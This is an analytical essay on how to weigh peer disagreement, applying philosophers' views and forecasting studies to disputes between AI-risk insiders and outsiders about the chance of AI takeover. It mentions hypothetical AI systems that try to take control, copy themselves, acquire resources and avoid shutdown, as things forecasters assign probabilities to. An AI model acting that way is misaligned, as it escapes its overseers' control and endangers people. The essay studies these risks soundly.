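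The two diners are *epistemic peers*, meaning that before the disagreement came to light, each had reason to think the other equally likely to be right. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view*, on which you should still think a peer as likely to be right as you are after you find that you disagree. He imagines that you and a friend call the winners of a long series of horse races without learning the results. If you give your own judgment a little extra weight, you might be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you should expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and so be very confident that you are the better judge, even though you have learned only that the two of you disagreed a hundred times.

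The diner would make a similar mistake if he reasoned that his friend must have miscalculated because the share is $43. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* proposes a principle of independence to rule this out, under which you may not rely on your own reasoning about the disputed question when deciding how much someone's opinion should count. Otherwise a layman could dismiss a whole profession because it disagrees with him.

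Giving a peer's opinion equal weight does not always mean meeting halfway. Christensen describes someone who limits his confidence in a claim to 92% because he knows he sometimes makes mistakes. He then learns that a peer considered the same claim and reached 91%. He should go above 92%, because her answer suggests that he did not make a mistake this time.

### When one answer is absurd

Now suppose the friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks the diner can almost ignore her. The diner's confidence that the answer is not $450 doesn't fully explain why. Someone can be 99.9999% sure that a friend's ticket has lost a million-ticket lottery and still have to think again if finding the winning number means adding up figures on the ticket and the friend gets a different sum.

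The diner who got $43 has compared his answer with the total on the bill, and the diner who got $450 apparently has not. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and it would have made him throw out $450 if he had got it himself. So the way he reached his answer gives him a reason to trust it that does not depend on his having got $43.

Elga explains a similar case, in which you and a friend get answers of $28 and $280, by asking whom you would have expected to be right before you did the sum. If you had imagined finding her answer insane, you would probably have expected to be right yourself. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of your earlier disagreements of this kind, you should think the two of you are equally likely to be right.

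Hayes found the idea of extinction ludicrous, and some insiders find an estimate of only 1% ludicrous. These reactions cancel out unless one side has done better in earlier disputes, and nobody has yet had to concede a dispute about AI takeover. To dismiss an outsider's figure as absurd, an insider needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone's views about AI. There are a few of these. For example, if an outsider gives a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2060 and a 1% chance that it will do so by 2100, at least one figure must be wrong, because the later date includes the earlier period.

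Careful people disagree about AI risk all the time, so an insider who has worked on the argument for years is in a weaker position than another of Christensen's diners, who does the sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator and gets $43 every time. If his friend claims to have been equally careful and to have got $45, he can hold firm. Two people that careful would almost never get different answers, so something strange has happened, and he knows that he isn't joking or drunk but can't be as sure about his friend. The researcher has no similar reason to doubt that the economist is serious.

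### Whether it matters who read the evidence correctly

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. He imagines two peers with the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis a probability of 0.2. One gives it 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly grants that the peer who read the evidence correctly may have to move, but finds it implausible that she should move as far as the one who misread it.

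In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but one peer is at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, so they compare notes and settle on 0.8. Kelly does not think a belief becomes reasonable because the person who holds it met someone who had made the same mistake. Two insiders at 70% and 90% who settle on 80% could be in this position. Kelly instead proposes the Total Evidence View, which holds that the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on who believes what.

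Christensen replies that responding properly to a disagreement does not correct a person's earlier mistakes. The person at 0.8 should have come down to 0.2 before he met anyone, and he still has the same reason to do so after moving to 0.5. Christensen also distinguishes the people who disagree from an onlooker. An onlooker who reads the evidence correctly has that evidence plus two opposing opinions, so he should end up somewhere below 0.5. The person who started at 0.2 is in a different position because she is trying to check her own opinion and cannot use it to check itself.

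If a safety researcher puts the risk from AI at 20% and an economist puts it at 1%, a bystander who has studied the arguments can treat both estimates as evidence alongside his own reading. The researcher has only her own reasons and the economist's estimate to go on. She can't count her 20% as further evidence, because it already reflects those reasons.

Kelly is right that people who reason badly do not reach a reasonable belief by compromising. But his view is hard to follow, because people who have misread the evidence usually think they have read it correctly. The researcher and the economist will each claim to be the person at 0.2. They could use a calculator at the restaurant, but on AI risk they can only go back over the reasoning. Kelly gives them a good reason to do that, since averaging would preserve any mistake they share.

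Kelly also thinks that the equal weight view requires the surprising assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. If the evidence could support either of two slightly different credences, two peers who held them would have no reason to move. It is hard to believe that the evidence on AI risk supports 20% and rules out 17%, so the researcher might reasonably ignore a colleague at 17%. She can't ignore the outsider at 1% on the same grounds, because if she admits that the evidence supports 1% just as well as 20%, she has no good reason to act on her own figure rather than his.

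### Ann and Beth

Elga saw that the equal weight view seems to leave people with hardly any opinions on politics and philosophy, because clever, well-informed people disagree about nearly everything in both. He answers that people have fewer peers on such questions than they think.

His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on this question, however clever and honest she finds her.

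One could object that Beth also disputes Ann's views on souls and rights, so Ann should set aside the whole cluster rather than assume she is right about them. Elga replies that if she did, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability left. Someone can set aside what the tabloids say about a film star and still have a view of her from meeting her, but if he sets aside his belief that the Earth exists, he can't say whether critics liked her last film. Ann's case is like the second, because her ideas about what makes someone a good judge of ethics are part of the ethics she would be setting aside. The equal weight view therefore doesn't determine how much weight to give the other person in a disagreement this deep.

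The researcher and the economist disagree about a similar cluster of questions:

- whether future AI systems will pursue goals
- whether one system could get far ahead of all the others
- how quickly firms will hand work over to machines
- whether earlier technologies are a good guide to this one
- whether governments would react in time

Insiders sometimes dismiss an outsider by saying that he doesn't understand superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This complaint is fair if he can't restate the argument. But the economist can, so in his case it can only mean that he gives the wrong answers to questions like these. The researcher is then treating him as Ann treats Beth, because she can know that his answers are wrong only if hers are right, and that is what they disagree about.

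The economist does the same if he says that insiders don't understand how economies absorb new technology. Each is using their own opinions to judge the other's competence, as in the fields that Nguyen calls cognitive islands.

On Elga's account, people end up deferring most to those who already agree with them on related matters. An outsider who thinks the insiders are wrong about one step will move them more than an outsider who thinks they are wrong about every step, even if the second is right. Elga says everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, since his view concerns only how far the bare fact of disagreement should move someone. He adds that his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

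The researcher might also reason that the economist disagrees with her so often that he must be unreliable. Christensen uses almanacs to show when this reasoning is legitimate. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. A man is sure that his own is a good one. He looks up a yes-or-no question and finds that a stranger's almanac gives the opposite answer. His confidence in his own almanac's answer should fall from 98% to 60%. But if the two almanacs also disagree about a second question, his confidence in the first answer should rise to 93%, and after a third disagreement it should exceed 99%, because by then the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs.

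This works because the man had separate grounds for trusting his almanac, such as who published it, and because the questions were unrelated. The researcher lacks comparable grounds for thinking that she is the reliable one about AI takeover, and her disagreements with the economist are connected. If he doubts that AI systems will pursue goals, he will disagree with her about a dozen later questions for that reason alone. She should not count those disagreements as a dozen separate mistakes on his part, since he could just as easily count them against her.

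### What neutral ground is left

Christensen is not sure that Ann has as little basis for judging Beth as Elga thinks. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments. How much this should move her depends on what people ought to do when they find little neutral ground. One possible rule is that you should move unless you have neutral reasons to think yourself the better judge. Christensen rejects this rule using the example of a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis has spoken to him and that nearly everyone else is deluded. The man disputes so much of what you believe that you would have almost no neutral reasons to think yourself the better judge, so the rule would require you to take him seriously.

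Christensen prefers the rule that you should move toward the other person's view to the extent that you have strong neutral reasons to think they are as good a judge as you are. The more two people disagree about, the fewer such reasons they can find, so the amount they should move falls gradually.

By that standard, the researcher should move somewhat toward the economist's view. Without relying on her own views about AI, she can find out whether he has passed the restatement test, how his past forecasts turned out, how long he has spent on the subject and whether he admits mistakes. But she can't turn these findings into an exact weight, because nobody knows how well these qualities predict being right about AI takeover.

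They would do better to start from the premise that he rejected in the restatement test. Suppose they both give a 25% chance that somebody builds an AI system that would try to take control. She thinks that people would then fail to stop it 80% of the time, while he says 4%, because he expects companies to notice early and withdraw the product. Their overall estimates are

0.25 × 0.80 = 20%

0.25 × 0.04 = 1%

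They now disagree about one question and agree about much of the background, so she has more evidence outside the dispute by which to judge him. If she considers him a peer on how companies behave, she should move about halfway, from 80% to 42%, which lowers her overall estimate to 10.5%. If she thinks he knows considerably more about companies and moves three quarters of the way, her overall estimate falls to about 6%. He should move towards her for the same reason, unless he has grounds outside the dispute for thinking he is the better judge.

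The fourth premise is therefore most plausible when the dispute is narrow and there is good neutral evidence of the outsider's ability. It is too strong as a rule for every disagreement.

Philosophers have not agreed on a general rule either. This is awkward for those who recommend moving towards the views of able colleagues who disagree, because by their own advice they should become less confident in that recommendation when such colleagues reject it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concludes that a rule of moving towards others' views on every subject can give incoherent advice about disagreement itself. He thinks a rule that exempts that subject can avoid the problem. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in his view than the view itself allowed.

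### Modesty and its critics

People in effective altruism have also debated this question, because they often have to decide whether to act against expert opinion. Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka argued about it at a conference in San Francisco in 2018. Lewis, a former doctor who had already defended *epistemic modesty* at length online, described himself as a radical on the subject. He thinks people should work out what an ideal group of experts would conclude and believe that, giving their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. For example, if you put your rubbish out and see that none of your neighbours has, you conclude that you have got the day wrong. Lewis applies the same reasoning to politics, where he has few strong views because informed people disagree.

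Oliver Habryka, who worked on the LessWrong website, accepted much of this in principle but thought it would go badly in practice. Someone who wants to defer must first decide who the experts are. If everyone is modest, the person who knows most about a subject may not realize that he is the expert. Lewis admitted that people can adjust their list of experts to get the answer they want, and that medicine has suffered when nurses deferred to doctors who were making terrible mistakes. He still thought that most people would do worse by relying on their own judgment.

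Yudkowsky had attacked modesty in a book the year before, arguing that an individual can sometimes do better than the experts, especially where the experts gain nothing by being right. AI risk looked like such a subject in 2010, when few professors had a professional reason to estimate the chance of extinction. Lewis conceded on stage that experts may not yet have tried to become good at predicting some important events. If so, a modest person has no considered expert opinion to defer to. But that is a reason to trust the professors' figure less, not to trust the insiders' figure more, and a crank can also claim that experts have no incentive to discover that he is right.

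In 2026 insiders were still arguing about deference, this time to superforecasters. Opponents said there are only a few good reasons to defer to someone. The person may have a good record on the exact subject in dispute, or come from a field, such as mathematics, that weeds out people who are wrong. They may keep producing arguments that change your mind when you check them. Or they may be honest and clearly much smarter than you. The opponents thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI risk.

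Defenders of deference replied that forecasting the effects of AI takes knowledge of the technology, of regulation, and of how technologies spread, and that nobody has a track record in all three. The people known as experts on AI risk often just have strong opinions about a complicated subject. If nobody is clearly an expert, combining several fairly independent opinions is probably better than trusting one person's, including your own.

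The opponents' conditions are sensible, but the researcher should apply them to herself too. She has no record of predicting AI takeovers, and her field can't weed out people who are wrong about them. If she thinks her colleagues' arguments are better than the superforecasters', she is judging those arguments by her own views about AI, as Ann would. The conditions are good reasons not to simply adopt a superforecaster's estimate, but they don't justify leaving her own at 20%.

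### Two figures instead of one

Both sides can have much of what they want if people distinguish two figures. A person's *own impression* is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments if she didn't know what anyone else thought. Her *all-things-considered credence* is what she believes after taking other people's opinions into account. The researcher's own impression might be 20% and her all-things-considered credence 10.5%. She can argue for 20% in discussions with colleagues and use 10.5% when making decisions.

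A group loses information when everyone reports only the estimate they reach after considering the others' opinions. Suppose 101 people investigate whether an AI system is safe, and each of them, working alone, would get the right answer 70% of the time. They announce their conclusions in turn, and each goes along with the majority of the opinions so far, including their own. If the first two say the system is safe, the third will say so too, even if his own work suggested otherwise, because he is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after him will do the same. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

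The chance that two people are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The whole group therefore ends up wrong about 16% of the time (9 out of every 58), exactly as often as two people who happen to agree, so the work of nearly everyone else is wasted. If all 101 had first reported what they found on their own, and their errors were independent, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand times, and everyone could then have deferred to it.

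Information can also disappear in a conversation between two people. If the researcher and the economist each move halfway toward the other's estimate, they will both report 10.5%. A bystander may think two experts from different fields independently reached the same figure. He won't know that one started at 20% and the other at 1%, or that they disagree about how companies behave.

Elga also mentions the danger that people will avoid thinking a question through if they can adopt their peers' combined opinion. This saves each person effort, but it leaves the group with fewer well-considered opinions to combine.

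Speakers have to make clear which figure they are giving. A minister who asks the researcher about the risk probably wants the figure she would act on, and she would mislead him if she said 20% without explaining that she had set aside the opinions of everyone who disagrees.

### When the figure changes a decision

Sometimes the researcher and the economist do not need to settle their disagreement, because they should do the same thing either way. Suppose a precaution costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the precaution removes a fraction f of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, it is worth taking when

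p × f × L > C

or in other words when p is greater than C/(f × L). If monitoring AI systems would remove a tenth of the risk and cost a thousandth as much as a catastrophe, the threshold is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. A bystander choosing between the two ways of averaging, which gave 14% and about 5%, should support the monitoring in either case. He would have to go below 1% before it stopped being worthwhile.

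Other decisions are more sensitive to how far one moves. Christensen describes two doctors who disagree about a dangerously ill patient. One is 65% confident in theory A and 35% in theory B, and the other has the figures reversed. The two theories call for different treatments, and the one for theory A is excruciating. Suppose each treatment saves the patient 90% of the time if its theory is true and 10% if it is false. At 65%, the first doctor expects the painful treatment to work 62% of the time and the other one 38%, which could justify the pain. If she gives her colleague equal weight and moves to 50%, she should expect each treatment to work half the time, so she has no reason to choose the painful one.

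The researcher could face a similar choice between two jobs. Suppose that in AI safety she would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one millionth of its current level, and in pandemic prevention she would reduce a 4% risk of an equally bad pandemic by two millionths of its current level. AI safety is the better choice only if the risk from AI is above 8%, so she should choose it if the risk is 14% and work on pandemics if it is 5%. If she moves halfway to the economist's view of how companies behave, her estimate is 10.5% and she should stay in AI safety. If she moves three quarters of the way, it is about 6% and she should change fields.

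## What studies comparing insiders and outsiders have found

If the safety researcher regards the economist as a peer on how companies behave, she should move her estimate about halfway towards his. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put people like them in contact for weeks or months, and both times most participants' estimates changed little.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

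From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

The organisers could not reward participants for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. Instead, they paid bonuses for arguments that persuaded other participants and used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for guessing what the other participants will forecast. The idea is that the best way to predict careful people's answers is to work out the right answer.

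The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians for any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for AI from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a post by Scott Alexander:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
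|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | about 0.4% | 3% |

The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at about 2%, and the median AI expert put it several times higher. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap may come from a general tendency to expect disasters, which has little to do with knowledge of AI.

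Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they didn't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But an honest insider would do the same if he thought the danger would come from machines that nobody had built yet. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run, which is more telling because people tend to make that mistake when they mostly discuss a subject with those who agree with them.

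The format probably didn't help. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions. He wanted to spend the time on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman abilities. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

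The people who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately they guess others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of every risk. This would favour the sceptics if reciprocal scoring identified good judges of the distant future, but nobody knows whether it does. The superforecasters also had an unfair advantage over the experts. They scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

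### Who counted as an expert

About 42% of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore partly compared insiders with outsiders, under the labels "experts" and "superforecasters". Someone who cites its 3% estimate as the opinion of AI experts may be repeating the insiders' own opinion to them.

This would matter most if, among 100 experts, the 42 who had been to a meetup gave the 42 highest estimates. The median of the whole group would then be at about the 86th percentile of the other 58. The true effect must be smaller, since some people go to a meetup once out of curiosity, and the 42% covers experts on every subject, not only AI.

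Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters, at rates of 51% and 19% according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. The commenter suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because scientists don't usually spend a summer arguing with strangers about the end of the world, while superforecasters are used to that kind of thing. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met.

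Another finding should make people cautious about very small estimates from anyone. The institute also surveyed the public and found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and one in 15 million when it asked for odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The examples that came with the question also differed, so asking for odds may not account for all of it. An employee of the institute thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. He may be right, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds had cut the superforecasters' estimate only tenfold, 0.4% would have become 0.04%.

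### How far one insider moved

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. In his post about the tournament, he admitted that it could have been designed to make him uncomfortable. He usually defends disagreeing with experts by saying they have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but neither excuse worked well here. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% and said he could not get it any lower.

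It is possible to work out how much weight that implies. In log-odds, 33% is −0.71, 25% is −1.10, 20% is −1.39, the experts' 3% is −3.48 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is −5.57. By going down to 25%, he moved

(1.10 − 0.71)/(3.48 − 0.71) = 14%

of the way to the experts. Going down to 20% would be 24% of the way. Measured against the superforecasters, he moved between 8% and 14% of the way. He was nowhere near giving either group equal weight, but he did about what the earlier table of weights would recommend for an outsider who knows a good deal less than the insiders or shares some of their mistakes.

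His reasons are less convincing than his arithmetic. He discounted the superforecasters mainly because their arguments, as McCluskey reported them, struck him as bad ones he had heard many times. Ann judged Beth the same way. He also joked that he wouldn't defer either, since neither group in the tournament had deferred to the other.

Alexander's better reason was that he suspected many participants had never met the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and had not had time to absorb it among a dozen other subjects. Field's survey later found that most AI experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", which is consistent with his suspicion. When Alexander wrote, the institute had already run a second study that could test it but had not yet published the results.

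### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by effective altruists, and some worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

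Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median concerned participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. In log-odds, the concerned group moved 5% of the way to the sceptics' starting point, and the sceptics moved 3% of the way to the concerned group's. These figures overstate how much the groups influenced each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public having begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

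The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so these numbers do not show how far apart insiders and outsiders usually are. The study is more useful for finding out why the participants disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations.

One explanation, Alexander's, was that the sceptics had not understood the argument or had not spent enough time on it. The evidence was moderately against this. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards, so most of the sceptics probably qualify as informed contrarians. Eighty hours is also about four times the length of the course that would have tested the same explanation on Field's experts. Insiders can still say that some outsiders reject their argument without knowing what it is, but they can't say that of these sceptics.

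Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of the ones they chose would have an answer by 2030. To see what a good crux looks like, take a concerned participant at 25% who thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. If it is yes, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it is no, she will go up to 29.7%. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two:

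0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average came to 15%, she would expect to become less worried, so she should lower her estimate now. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that a question like this is worth between 5% and 10% as much to her as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half the participants in each group had a question that valuable.

Both sides may learn something from the answer to a question without moving closer together. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would impress them far more than theory, and the concerned group said that years without one would reassure them. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, the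 answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of it. Many popular topics, such as the effect of AI on the economy in the next few years, were even less useful.

The institute found that disagreement about the longer term explained much more. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. When asked for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

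The two groups nearly agreed when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the sceptics gave 30%. This question changed both the period and the outcomes, so the answers don't show how much each change contributed to the agreement. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about nineteen times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. They must therefore expect most of the harm to come later or to be less severe than extinction.

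The definition of existential catastrophe also matters. In this study, it meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. If machines took over the world and left a billion people living comfortably but with no say in anything, many insiders would call that an existential catastrophe, but it would not count under this definition. A sceptic can therefore give 0.12% and still think a takeover much more likely. Some of the sceptics were worried, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

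The last explanation, which had some support, was that the groups' views of the world differed beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with many steps, which the sceptics thought was a poor way to predict the future. There are examples to support either starting point, and the participants could not have settled which was better by discussing AI.

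For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. It may be sensible to be swayed by peers, since a friend whose judgment you trust probably has a reason for changing his mind, but people who wait for one another do not give independent opinions.

### Causes, forecasts and values

An insider might want to ignore an outsider who cares less about the distant future, because no argument about technology would settle their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for disagreements of this kind in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, where scientists, company heads and critics talk at length about AI. They had several language models break down each guest's opinions into premises, including unstated ones. The models then paired optimistic opinions with pessimistic ones and identified where the two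 sides could not both be right.

On existential risk, they classified these points as follows, leaving out any that would disappear once the speakers had settled another one:

| Type of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whether many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Whether superhuman abilities will arrive gradually | 25.7% |
| Factual | Whether the record of past countermeasures covers disasters with no second chance | 19.0% |
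| About values | Whether an outcome is desirable | 11.1% |

The examples in the first three rows come from a comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people will have time to fix mistakes and whether the mistakes will be fixable.

The models could have missed values that guests took for granted. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did look for unstated premises, and that values played a much larger part when guests discussed whether AI companions are good for people. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no objection to 196, but they checked only whether the models had reported the guests' reasoning properly, which is easier than deciding why two guests disagree. The podcast's host also chose the guests,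 and people on a podcast may give reasons that sound better than the ones that persuaded them.

Still, the adversarial collaboration used a very different method and pointed the same way. If both are right, the researcher can't dismiss the economist's 1% as a difference in taste. The economist is making a claim about how companies, governments and machines behave, and the weight given to his opinion should depend on how much he knows about that. Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that research can narrow causal disagreements. It can in principle, but that would require a safe way to test whether good AI systems can contain a bad one.

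### Who has been right so far

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

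| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

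The last column contains likelihood ratios. Suppose an observer thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, he could multiply the ratios and would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are closely connected, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised scores on everything. If he treats them as a single surprise, he should favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right odds are probably between these two figures, and closer to 3 to 1.

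The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. These results don't show whether the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't, or whether specialists generally expect fast progress in the technology they study and happened to be right about AI.

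Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be luck. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

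The tournament does not support the claim that superforecasters beat experts in AI, though people often recommend deferring to superforecasters on AI risk because they "beat the experts." Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered work on superforecasters, identified them using questions that were mostly about politics and economics and had answers within about two years. In the tournament, superforecasters did about as well as experts overall, which is impressive for people outside the field, but they did worse on the AI questions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. These results don't show that AI experts are better judges of catastrophe, either.

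Two simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue, did at least as well as the typical individual in either group. They benefited from the choice of questions, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change will be right about extinction every year until extinction happens, so its record is little evidence of how large the risk is.

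The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. It still did not clearly beat the simple trend. Averaging helps when people's errors cancel out, but both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI tests. Averaging the two groups would have been more accurate than using the superforecasters alone, but less accurate than using the experts alone.

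The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on questions with early answers and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-range estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

That rules out a strong connection, but a modest one could have escaped notice. Thirty-eight questions measure a forecaster's skill imperfectly, because luck affects the score. If r is the real correlation between skill and worry, and q is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill, the correlation that researchers should expect to see is

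r × √q

If the true correlation, r, is 0.3 and a quarter of the variation reflects skill, the researchers would expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5 (the square root of a quarter), or 0.15. With 169 participants, they would have only about an even chance of distinguishing that from zero. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

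For now, how much weight a bystander should give each group depends on the question. If he wants to know what AI systems will be able to do in two years, he should listen somewhat more to the AI experts and raise both groups' figures, since both have been too low. If he wants to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, the scores give him no reason to prefer either group. He needs other grounds, such as whether someone can name the step in the argument he rejects and knows the subject it belongs to. The same distinction applies to the safety researcher. She can fairly say that people like the economist were slow to see how fast AI would improve. But the economist in the example accepts her 25% chance of an AI system that would try to take control. He disputes only what companies would do about it, and a mistake about benchmarks has little bearing on that.

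### Estimates in 2026

The superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI progress. Since the summer of 2025, the institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In the first wave, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century (such as electricity) and 9 of a millennium (such as agriculture). When it repeated the question in spring 2026, the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap shrank by about half in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'.

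On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the best system to manage tasks of between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a system that could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so all three groups may have been too cautious again.

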